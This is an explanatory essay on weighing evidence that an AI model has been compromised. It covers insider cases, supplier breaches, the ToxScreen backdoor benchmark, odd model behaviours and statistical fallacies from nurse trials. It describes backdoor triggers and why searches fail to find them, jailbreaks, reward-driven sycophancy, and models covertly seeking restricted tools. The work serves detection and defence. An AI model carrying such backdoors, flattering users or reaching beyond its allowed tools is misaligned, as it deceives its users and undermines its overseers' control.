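Some accounts now belong to AI agents. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations should treat AI models with access to sensitive systems as possible insiders, and cites tests in which models covertly tried to reach restricted tools. It also points out that official definitions of insider risk include carelessness and honest mistakes. A company's count of insider incidents therefore probably overstates how many malicious insiders it has had.

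### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Security footage showed an engineer near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there.

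ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes how OpenAI narrowed the search. OpenAI says it used its own models to identify the device and its origin. It also put a camera in the room, which, according to the FBI, recorded an engineer coming in and checking behind the television. According to the criminal complaint, he had also used an office tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars. OpenAI dismissed him, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October.

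These are allegations, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026). The reported charge is using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, not stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. The complaint does not allege spying, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Granting bail in November, the judge said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

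*Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), from the local news site Focal News, reports prosecutors' claim that investigators found dozens of recordings, some with AI-generated transcripts, and that the engineer was in regular contact with people connected to the Saudi government. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that prosecutors were due to ask a judge on 3 December to return him to custody, arguing that those ties give him a reason to flee.

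Even if every allegation is true, the case is weak evidence that OpenAI's models have been compromised. A microphone collects speech and cannot change a dataset, so the device fits information theft much better than tampering. Developers rarely find hidden recorders, but that rarity alone doesn't make a discovery strong evidence of compromise. If 1 in 1,000 developers with sound models finds a recorder in a given year, and 2 in 1,000 with compromised models do, the likelihood ratio is only 2.

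The engineer's ordinary access matters more than the recorder. He had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, and someone willing to bug a meeting room might also be willing to misuse an account. OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" that he had inappropriately accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. How reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly the company looked, and OpenAI did not mention training data. An investigator would want to list every dataset, training run and prompt that his account could change, and check the changes against the approvals. Because the charge is unproved, she should check other accounts too.

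### Why nationality is not an indicator

The Justice Department put the man's nationality first in its headline, but the evidence it describes is about his conduct. In warning intelligence, an indicator is an event, listed in advance, that analysts would expect if a given threat were developing. Nationality doesn't meet this definition, because it stays the same whether or not anyone has recruited the person.

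Some politicians want AI companies to count the Chinese nationals they employ. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, reproduces a letter that asked nine companies for this number and how many of those employees can reach model weights. The letter cites a 2025 report which found that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese as a matter of policy, and that people with family or money in China are especially vulnerable to pressure.

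Suppose a foreign service recruits members of one group at three times the rate of everyone else. If the group makes up 30% of the staff, it will supply about 56% of the recruits, so membership has a likelihood ratio of 56% ÷ 30%, or about 1.9. If one employee in 10,000 is a recruit, then about two in 10,000 members of the group are recruits, and the other 9,998 are innocent. An investigator who watched only this group would miss 44% of the recruits, and more once the service noticed and began to approach other people.

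Broader categories are even less informative. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. If every recruit came from that 70%, the ratio would be only 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4.

This small gain comes with serious harms. Just Security argues that treating every foreign national as a presumed risk would push researchers abroad, with China as the main alternative. Restrictions can also stop work immediately. In June 2026 the US government required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models. The company could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, including its own foreign staff. Suspicion of a group also leads to false accusations against employees and deprives the company of evidence, because an engineer who expects an approach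 to count against her has a reason not to report it.

Just Security prefers to judge people by their contacts and conduct, and to scale the checks to the harm their access could do. It points to US arms-export rules, under which nationality alone does not bar access and companies screen for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. This is better, but those contacts include regular travel to a country and continuing contact with its nationals, so an immigrant who visits her parents every year could meet the test. Investigators should give ordinary family ties a likelihood ratio close to 1. Specific events can be indicators, such as a threat against a relative or a demand for help in return for a favour. Staff are more likely to report such events if they expect the company to help them.

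### Breaches at suppliers

The start-up Mercor recruits specialists in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor confirmed a security breach linked to an attack on LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. The hacking gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data, according to The Record (2026). The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations.

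Breaches like this are common. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that the LiteLLM attack affected more than 2,500 organisations, so the fact that Mercor was one of them gives little reason to think that anyone was targeting AI models in particular. A large developer also has many suppliers. If it has 50, and each has an independent 2% chance of a breach in any year, at least one will be breached in about 64% of years. News that some supplier has been breached then has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.6.

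A breach at a company that makes training data deserves more attention than one at a payroll firm, but the available evidence about the Mercor breach suggests theft rather than tampering. *AISN #71*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, describes hackers who stole Mercor's data and auctioned it, and cites a source who said that Mercor had paid their ransom. It does not mention altered data. The auction is also some evidence that the same hackers did not tamper with the data, because poisoned data works only if customers train on it, and a public sale prompts them to check it.

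Tampering by somebody else is still possible. According to CAIS, the stolen material includes internal data that could help someone impersonate Mercor's experts. These experts write training examples, so an impostor could submit poisoned ones through the normal process, even months after Mercor had fixed the original vulnerability. LiteLLM is another possible route, because a malicious version of the library could change prompts on their way to a model. However, the harm described in the OECD's summary is the exposure of passwords and keys.

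The break-in did not affect models that finished training before it happened. For data that Mercor delivered before then, a customer's own copy should match the one used in training. That leaves data delivered since. The customer first needs to find out whether the intruders could write to Mercor's datasets or only read them, and which experts changed their login or payment details after the breach, because those experts' examples are the ones to read first.

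## Odd behaviour in the model as a sign of tampering

Theft would not make a model act strangely, so an investigator who sees odd behaviour has to weigh tampering against operational faults and unintended effects of training. Faults are common and every large model has habits that nobody planned, so finding some odd habit has a likelihood ratio of about 1. A particular habit can be much stronger evidence of tampering if ordinary training and faults would rarely produce it.

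### Side effects of planted backdoors

A backdoor may change a model in ways its maker did not intend, and an investigator might notice those changes without finding the trigger. Anthony Hughes and colleagues measured such changes in *ToxScreen*, a benchmark they built mainly to test whether an investigator can recover a trigger. It contains about 800 backdoored versions of six openly available models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For every type of backdoor, they also trained a matched clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples.

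Some of the backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, label dangerous messages as safe, or answer in a gloomy tone. Their triggers include the token "pls", a phrase giving the year as 2027, and various names for Joe Biden. In other models, any mention of Elon Musk triggers disparaging remarks about him.

Hughes and colleagues imagined an investigator who has the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour she fears, but has no training data, no clean copy of the model and no idea what the trigger is. Their most successful method was a plain search through about 24,000 random tokens (the words and fragments of words that a model reads), with the planted trigger added to the list. They inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts and counted how often the model misbehaved. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

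A real investigator would do worse, because nobody would give her a list of candidates that includes the trigger. She could find "pls" by trying every token in the model's vocabulary, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ sequences of five, too many to test. The search also inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training, a position she would not know. Some of the trigger's first-place rankings also mean little. In one backdoored safety classifier, 97% of the random candidates changed the verdict too. In another, 22 other strings outranked the trigger.

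Hughes and colleagues report that three methods that need no list never recovered a trigger, although they describe only two of the methods. These methods start from an arbitrary string and change it token by token to make misbehaviour more likely, using the model's internal gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the output. They kept finding jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that get past a model's safety training whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor.

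The team could filter out most of the jailbreaks by adding each candidate trigger to the prompt and measuring how sensitive the model's refusal mechanism remained. A planted trigger bypasses that mechanism, so the sensitivity drops, whereas most jailbreaks leave it fairly high. But the filter only sorts candidates, so someone still has to think of the trigger first.

The backdoors had little effect on most abilities. Average accuracy on four standard tests stayed within about 2.5 points of the matched clean models. The exception was TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Its scores changed by up to 10 points. Backdoors that suppress refusals lowered the score, and those that change the model's tone or its treatment of Musk raised it.

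Some of the backdoored models were also easy to jailbreak in general. In one version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama, the median random token got the model to comply with 53% of harmful requests. Backdoors also responded to phrases other than their intended triggers. A Llama model trained to respond to names for Joe Biden also responded to phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. Ordinary users might therefore set off a backdoor by accident. An attacker may try to suppress these side effects by training the model to match the original model on every input without the trigger. In these experiments, that worked for some tone-changing backdoors but mostly ruined those that suppress refusals.

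### What a side effect is worth without a clean model

Hughes and colleagues conclude that a defender can use shifts in TruthfulQA scores to flag tampering. However, they measured the shifts against matched clean models, even though they rule out a clean reference model as unrealistic in their own scenario. A real investigator can usually compare the suspect model only with the previous release, which differs from it in many legitimate ways. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) also changes test scores, and Hughes and colleagues attribute shifts of a few points to it.

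Suppose a developer looks through its past updates and finds that one in five moved the TruthfulQA score by 10 points or more. A shift of that size has a likelihood ratio of at most 5. The real ratio would be much lower, because 10 points was the largest shift in the experiment, not a typical one. If a quarter of backdoored models moved that far, the ratio would be 25% ÷ 20%, or 1.25. Since some backdoors raise the score, the investigator would have to treat improvements as suspiciously as declines.

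General weakness to jailbreaks is also an ambiguous sign of tampering. Hughes and colleagues call a broadly jailbreakable model anomalous, but a model can be easy to jailbreak because its safety training was poor. To weigh this sign, an investigator would need to know how many uncompromised models of the same size and generation are equally easy to jailbreak.

A developer that has kept its training data can sometimes train a comparison model itself. If it suspects one edited dataset, it can repeat the post-training with the unedited version and compare the two models. It should train several copies of each, because even runs on identical data differ a little by chance. The method is affordable for post-training but hardly for pre-training, and it works only if the poison is in the part the developer replaces, since otherwise both models contain it.

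Outsiders have to use other companies' models as a baseline. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for R1, the DeepSeek model described earlier. R1's answers deviated from those of the other models in all ten categories of a set of 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, but not on 100 questions about American politics. Most of the other models were Western, and a comparison with Chinese models might have given a different result. The copy of R1 that Amazon hosts did not deviate on the Chinese questions, so an investigator cannot tell from a model's name alone what behaviour to expect.

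### A rogue edit and two runs of faults

Some of the best evidence about odd behaviour comes from cases where a company later published the cause. Of these cases, only the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt in May 2025 involved tampering. For a few hours, the chatbot repeatedly brought up "white genocide". 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes it doing so even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. 404 Media's first explanation was that language models are "reflections of the people who program them". According to Grok's replies to users, its instructions required it to accept the claim, but models often generate false details about their instructions, so the replies were weak evidence.

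xAI's statement about the prompt settled the matter, as far as anything did. The company named nobody and did not publish the altered text. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025), and after the May incident Grok's prompts appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. Outsiders can now look for suspicious edits there, provided that the published prompt is the one in use.

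Users of Anthropic's Claude noticed something less specific in August and September 2025, when answers got worse, apparently at random. In Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident log, the company denied that it ever intentionally degrades its models because of demand, which suggests what some users suspected. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, attributes the decline to three overlapping bugs:

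- A routing error sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests from 5 August, and 16% at its peak on 31 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic.
- A misconfiguration on some servers made unlikely tokens likely, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.
- A fault in a compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration.

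Engineers found the causes by matching symptoms to particular changes in code and configuration. They could not reproduce the compiler fault in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. Anthropic's regular evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations where it occurred.

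Whether the Chinese characters appeared depended on which server handled a request, regardless of what the user had asked, and customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms did not get them. Someone looking for foreign interference could have treated the characters as important evidence, but a backdoor in the weights would be present wherever those weights were used. Running the same weights on different machines is therefore a good way to separate a serving fault from a trained behaviour, though an altered copy of the model on some of the servers would produce the same pattern as a fault. Comparing checksums of the model files would distinguish an altered copy from a fault.

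Something similar happened to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in 2026. Users found it forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. One of them, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of her session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again denies intentional degradation and gives three causes. On 4 March the company had reduced the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it told the model to keep its answers short.

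Anthropic could rule out the weights early on because customers who accessed the same models directly had no such trouble. Engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure its effect, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance. Each change had a precise date, but the changes affected different users at different times, so from outside they looked like a gradual decline with no clear beginning.

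### Habits that came from rewards

Reinforcement learning is a stage of post-training in which software scores a model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Badly chosen scores, called rewards, can produce behaviour nobody wanted. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, encourage their anger and endorse impulsive decisions. The company started to withdraw it within three days.

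OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of why the model became sycophantic. A combination of adjustments, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably weakened the main reward, which had held flattery in check. Automated evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had gone well, but some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. The testers had noticed something that the evaluations and the trial missed, although unease like theirs is hard to express as a likelihood ratio.

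Withdrawing the update gave good evidence that something in it caused the flattery, but no evidence about which part did or what anyone intended, since a poisoned dataset in the same update would have been removed along with the new reward. The case for an innocent cause rests on that reward, which readily explains the flattery because people tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

The next odd behaviour that OpenAI made public looked much more like a backdoor. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Two-thirds of the uses appeared in responses written under an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for only 2.5% of all responses. By those figures, the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. OpenAI considered whether the model had picked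 up an internet fashion, but in that case the word should have been spread fairly evenly across responses. An investigator who knew only this might well have taken the personality's prompt for a backdoor trigger.

OpenAI found the cause by comparing pairs of answers to the same training task, one with a goblin or gremlin and one without. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to score the answers with creatures higher. The habit had also spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's own outputs as training data. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used these words even more than its predecessor. An odd habit that persists from one model to the next is therefore poor evidence of repeated tampering.

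### The disputed case of DeepSeek's insecure code

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. The company combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer, sent each combination to the model five times, and had an AI judge rate the code for security. The code had serious flaws in 19% of answers when no customer was mentioned and in 27.2% when the customer was described as "an industrial control system based in Tibet".

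Some readers took this as a sign of sabotage. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* called the effect of political context "the smoking gun". But CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to determine the cause, and thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to comply with Chinese law, which requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", had taught it to associate certain names with bad things, and that these associations then affected its code. Such associations can be quite general. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026), which traces geopolitical bias to post-training, found that models' attitudes to invented countries varied with the language each country's name sounded like.

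The Tibet figure is also less striking than it looks, because the request involved an industrial control system as well as Tibet. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes a Washington Post report on CrowdStrike's research that gives a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems with no place or group mentioned. If that number comes from the same experiment, industrial control accounts for nearly half of the rise. Each percentage is based on 250 answers, so there were 11 more flawed answers when Tibet was mentioned, 68 instead of 57. If the answers are independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four.

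For an industrial control system run by Islamic State, the rate of flawed code was 42.1%. The Chinese government has no obvious reason to single out that customer, so the result looks more like a general reaction to groups the model has learned to treat as bad than like a backdoor serving Beijing. Lawfare suspected CrowdStrike of picking out the most egregious results. The LessWrong user gersonkroiz tried to replicate the finding with software that checks code for known flaws, and saw no noticeable difference between two of the triggers and a control. In gersonkroiz's other test, an AI judge rated 85% of the code vulnerable even without a trigger, and a commenter suspected that the tasks were too hard or the grading too strict.

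Some of the evidence is stronger. CrowdStrike found statistically significant effects for several terms, and R1 refused to write code for the spiritual movement Falun Gong in 45% of cases, whereas Western models almost always complied. R1 often planned the whole answer in its reasoning and then refused to give it. CrowdStrike ran the weights directly, without DeepSeek's app, so the refusals must come from training. They are probably deliberate, but a developer that trains its own model to follow its country's censorship rules has not compromised it in the sense used here, because the change was authorised.

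### What makes a quirk diagnostic

A quirk is stronger evidence of tampering if it benefits someone identifiable, appears only under a narrow condition, began with a change that can be dated, and has no known training incentive that explains it. Anthropic's bugs show that investigators should also rule out operational faults. The six cases compare as follows.

| Case | Who benefits | Condition | Start | Innocent explanation |
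| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok, 2025 | Whoever wanted the claim spread | None, it appeared under unrelated questions | Hours before users noticed | None published |
| Claude, 2025 | Nobody | The server, not the question | Three dates, found later | Bugs |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | At most OpenAI, if flattery keeps users | None | The update of 24–25 April | Reward from user ratings |
| Goblins, 2025–26 | Nobody | Mostly one personality setting | Around GPT-5.1 | Reward for sounding nerdy |
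| Claude Code, 2026 | At most Anthropic, through lower computing costs | Partly, idle sessions | Three dates, found later | Product changes and a bug |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Perhaps the Chinese government | Sensitive names, but also Islamic State | Unknown | Political training |

In the one confirmed case of tampering, the attack on Grok, the odd behaviour was not limited to a narrow condition. The quirk that was most narrowly limited turned out not to be caused by tampering. This is partly because the attack on Grok was crude. Backdoors need rare triggers, so checking whether odd behaviour appears only under a narrow condition is more useful for detecting them than for detecting edited prompts. The cases are too few, and too dependent on what companies chose to publish, to estimate likelihood ratios.

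Suppose, though, that 10% of compromised models and 1% of uncompromised ones show a quirk that passes all four tests. Seeing such a quirk would multiply the odds of compromise by 10, while seeing none would multiply them by 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.91.

An investigator can change the names in her prompts to see who benefits from the model's behaviour, as Lamerton and Roger did with politicians. If a model has begun to recommend one company's products, she can ask it about that company's competitors and about invented companies. She should also consider who would gain enough to risk tampering with the model, since almost any bias favours somebody. Even an obvious beneficiary may be innocent, as Musk may have been when Grok 4 consulted his opinions.

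An investigator can look for the condition that triggers the behaviour by varying one feature of the prompt at a time. CrowdStrike did not do this when it compared prompts that mentioned a customer in Tibet with prompts that mentioned no customer. Conditions that would make sense to an attacker are more suspicious than arbitrary ones. For example, if a model favours a product only when the user works in government procurement, that is harder to explain as an accident than if it favours the product in long conversations.

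To find out when the quirk began, the investigator can run the prompts that reveal it on saved copies of the model from successive stages of training. The first copy that shows the quirk narrows the cause to whatever changed since the previous copy. She can then compare that interval with the access records and with any approaches to staff. The date when users first complained is much less reliable, because a backdoor may have been in the model for months before anyone triggered it. A start date that matches an approved update doesn't rule out tampering, because an insider may have slipped poisoned data into that update.

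OpenAI's goblin investigation provides a way to check whether training rewarded a quirk. The investigator collects pairs of answers to the same task, one with the quirk and one without, and checks which gets the higher reward. If the answers with the quirk do, she has probably found how the model learned it, but she still needs to know who wrote the reward and who approved it. An engineer can tamper with a reward as well as a dataset, and a reward secretly adjusted to favour one company's products would be direct evidence of compromise.

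## How weak signs combine, and how they mislead

An investigator usually has several signs to weigh, each of which is weak evidence on its own. If the signs are independent, she can multiply their likelihood ratios and apply Bayes' rule to the product. The example below shows this calculation for an imaginary company, using illustrative figures.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 models like the company's is compromised. The company learns that someone offering paid consulting work has approached two of its engineers. Its access records show that an account wrote to the fine-tuning data outside working hours. The finished model favours one supplier when users ask what to buy. An audit then finds nothing, but audits of this kind catch only 20% of compromised models, so the clean result is only weak evidence against compromise.

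| Sign (all figures illustrative) | Probability if compromised | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approaches to two engineers | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Out-of-hours write access to fine-tuning data | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 |
| Model favours one supplier | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Clean audit | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

The ratios multiply to about 48, which raises the odds of compromise from 1:999 to about 48:999, a probability of about 4.6%.

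The approaches count as one sign because the same recruiter probably made both. If the investigator gave each engineer a separate ratio of 2, the probability would be nearly 9%. Six CIA analysts faced this problem of double counting in September 1969, when they estimated every week how likely the Soviet Union was to attack China. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes merging their lists of relevant events into one. In his example, one analyst lists a Soviet diplomatic probe of how the United States would react to a war, another lists a war-related contact between US and Soviet officials, and both mean the same event.

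### When one cause explains two signs

Very different signs can share a cause. The figure of 48 assumes that odd access and a bias towards a supplier are independent among sound models. If they are related, then of every 1,000 sound models, 20 would have the access and 2 of those would also have the bias. The pair would then have a probability of 0.002 in a sound model and 0.06 in a compromised one, for a joint ratio of 30.

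Suppose an engineer repaired a damaged file late one evening, did not document it, and accidentally left many copies of the same favourable reviews in the data. The repair would explain both the access and the bias. If 9 in every 1,000 sound models have had such a repair, and it always leaves both signs, then about 10 in 1,000 will show both signs, nine because of a repair and one by coincidence. This raises the probability of seeing both signs in a sound model from 0.002 to 0.01, which lowers the joint ratio from 30 to 6 and the probability of compromise from 4.6% to about 1%.

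Signs can also be linked in compromised models. Someone who edits the data at night to promote a supplier will produce both the odd access and the bias. If half of the compromised models with the odd access also had the bias, instead of a fifth, a compromised model would show both signs with probability 0.15. The joint ratio would then be 15, and the probability of compromise would be about 2.4%. An investigator who looks only for innocent links between the signs will give them too little weight.

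It would also help to check whether a repair caused both signs. If old versions of the file confirm that it did, the signs are no longer evidence of tampering, and the probability of tampering drops to about 0.2%. If she can rule a repair out, she can exclude nine of every ten sound models with both signs, and the probability rises to about 9%. A second audit like the first would hardly change the probability.

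Courts have been misled by evidence that wrongly treated events as independent. In 1999 an English court convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons, after a paediatrician testified that the chance of two cot deaths in such a family was 1 in 73 million. He had squared the chance of one such death, about 1 in 8,500. Squaring is right only if the two deaths are independent, and they may not be, because brothers share genes and a home. An appeal court overturned the conviction in 2003.

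*Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society on clusters of hospital deaths, gives an invented example with a less obvious shared cause. Ten suspicious deaths occur during a nurse's 15 shifts, and six during the 30 shifts when she is away. If her presence made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But she works eight of the ten morning shifts, and more patients die in the morning. Once the analysis accounts for time of day, such a gap would arise by chance about 38% of the time.

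Nobody can allow for a cause they have not thought of. A rise in deaths on one English neonatal ward looked sinister until a statistician worked out when it had begun, and a neonatologist recognised that date as the time when the ward's supplier of milk formula had changed.

*Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, which Zlotnick wrote after taking part in CIA tests of the method, connects the problem with catch-all hypotheses. When a large country moves troops towards a small neighbour's border, the movements can look like stronger evidence of an invasion than they are, because "no invasion" covers both a quiet border and a campaign of threats that stops just short of war. If earlier warnings and propaganda have already ruled out the quiet border, the troop movements are almost as likely without an invasion as with one, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. "Not compromised" is also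 a catch-all, which is why the undocumented repair needed its own estimate.

### Searching until something turns up

Suppose the company runs 200 independent checks on its logs, data and model, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%. An uncompromised system will still set off at least one alarm about 87% of the time (1 − 0.99^200), and the average number of false alarms will be two.

Suppose also that tampering would make one of the 200 checks go off half the time, but nobody knows which one. A manager who heard only about a single alarm would give it a ratio of 50% ÷ 1%, or 50. If the manager saw all 200 results, a single alarm would have a ratio of about 0.75, slightly lowering the odds of compromise, because a sound system would produce two alarms on average. Five alarms would have a ratio of only about 1.7.

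The same mistake can come from describing a sign too precisely after seeing it. In the worked case, the probability that a sound model favours some supplier is 0.1. If there are 100 equally likely suppliers, the probability that it favours the particular one observed is 0.001. An investigator who divided 0.2 by that figure would get a ratio of 200 instead of 2. She has to describe the sign equally narrowly in both probabilities. Unless she has a separate reason to suspect that supplier, the 0.2 then becomes 0.002 and the ratio is 2 again.

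When people notice something odd without having planned a search, they have no list of checks to count. Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008), in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse*, compare this to a lottery. Someone on a certain street in Leiden wins. The chance that anyone on that street would win was tiny, but so was the chance for every other street, and nobody would have mentioned this one before the draw. One could equally calculate the chance for all of Leiden or the whole province, and no rule determines which is correct. As with the access logs, a company should decide beforehand which alarms count and report the clean results along with the alarms.

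### The prosecutor's fallacy

The prosecutor's fallacy mistakes the probability of the evidence if the suspect is innocent for the probability that the suspect is innocent given the evidence. In the worked case, out-of-hours write access occurs with 2% of sound models. Someone who commits the fallacy concludes that a model with this sign has a 2% chance of being sound, and so a 98% chance of being compromised. On that sign alone, the chance of compromise is about 1.5%, because the odds rise only from 1:999 to 15:999.

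The mistake becomes more tempting as the first probability gets smaller. At the 1988 trial of Jane Bolding, an American nurse, an epidemiologist put the chance of so many cardiac arrests occurring by coincidence at 1 in 100 trillion. Bolding had been the main nurse on duty for 57 of them, and no other nurse had exceeded five in a comparable period. The judge acquitted her because the state had at most shown that she was present. Even if the figure was right, it addressed only pure chance and not other innocent explanations, such as sicker patients. Green and colleagues add that even if a cluster of deaths is a million times more likely when a nurse is a murderer, coincidence could still be the better explanation, because so few nurses are murderers.

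### Lucia de Berk and the making of a record

In 2003 a Dutch court sentenced the nurse Lucia de Berk to life imprisonment for murdering patients. Henk Elffers, a law psychologist, had written a statistical report for the prosecution on 27 deaths and resuscitations on three wards. De Berk had been on duty for 14 of them, although she worked only 201 of the 1,734 shifts. Elffers put the chance of an innocent nurse being present at so many incidents at 1 in 342 million.

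Elffers reached his figure partly by multiplying the results for the three wards. Meester and colleagues point out that this method would give a nurse with an average record on each of 100 wards a chance of less than one in a billion billion billion. Elffers also assumed that every nurse was equally likely to meet an incident on any shift. When Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010) let that rate vary between nurses in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, the same data gave a chance of about 1 in 49. They had no data on how much nurses differ, so 1 in 49 is not the true figure either, but most of the difference between the two figures came from an assumption nobody had examined.

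Elffers warned the court that his figure did not prove murder, and suggested that the nurse might have been bad at her job, had harder shifts, or been set up. According to Meester and colleagues, two of whom were expert witnesses in the appeal, the judges still committed the prosecutor's fallacy while questioning them.

The data also had flaws that better arithmetic could not have fixed. Gill, Fenton and Lagnado (2021) report in *Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases* that people already convinced they had a serial killer compiled one hospital's list of events in a great hurry. The list had some events in the wrong shift and omitted others that seemed easy to explain. One event first attributed to de Berk had happened while she was on holiday. Several medical experts said they considered events suspicious because she had been there, and the number of suspicious events on her shifts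 then became evidence against her. A court acquitted her in 2010.

Even a mild bias of this kind has large effects. Green and colleagues imagine a hospital where deaths double from 100 to 200 a year for reasons unrelated to a newly hired nurse. If pathologists classify a tenth of all deaths as suspicious, they find 10 before she arrived and 20 afterwards. If their suspicion of her shifts those rates to 5% before and 15% after, they find 5 and 30, and the risk seems to have risen sixfold instead of twofold.

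Reviewers who have heard that a model is under suspicion may also see favouritism in answers they would normally call neutral. Suppose they then label as biased a fifth of the models they would otherwise have called neutral, whether or not those models are compromised. In the worked case, 36% of compromised models and 28% of sound ones would get the label, and its likelihood ratio would fall from 2 to about 1.3. If the reviewers also base their labels partly on the unusual access records, an investigator who multiplies the label's ratio by the ratio for those records will count the access evidence twice.

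Green and colleagues recommend that one lead investigator know the whole case while specialists see only what they need for their task. A company could mix the suspect model's answers with those of other models, remove the names and have reviewers rate them. It could do the same with the access records of several engineers.

Disbelief also distorts evidence. Zlotnick gives the example of Cuban refugees who reported seeing missiles near Havana in 1962. An analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never do anything so foolish had a reason to doubt the refugees. A security team that is proud of its controls might dismiss a real warning in the same way.

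### What missing evidence is worth

A search that finds no trace of tampering makes compromise less likely. The judges in de Berk's case wrongly took the lack of evidence of how she had killed many of the patients as a sign of her cunning. If an investigator treats both traces and their absence as signs of a skilled attacker, no finding can refute the suspicion.

Silence counts only as far as a record would have existed. Suppose that 80% of compromises involve an unapproved edit to the training data, that 5% of sound models have had one too, and that a search finds none. If the company's records would have preserved a share *c* of such edits, the likelihood ratio of finding nothing is:

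(1 − 0.80 × *c*) ÷ (1 − 0.05 × *c*)

With complete records, the ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21, which divides the odds by nearly five. If the records would have preserved half the edits, the ratio is about 0.62, and if they would have preserved a tenth, it is about 0.92. With no records it is 1, so the search doesn't change the odds. *c* is lower if an insider can delete entries or if the company keeps the log for only 30 days.

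A small model in Gill and colleagues' article on nurse cases shows how much can depend on whether investigators find hard evidence. It starts with a one-in-a-million chance that a nurse is a serial killer. A cluster of deaths raises that chance to 0.9%, and raises the chance of some unknown change at the hospital to above 90%. If investigators then find hard evidence of one murder, the probability that she is a killer rises to just under 90%. If they look and find none, it falls almost to zero.

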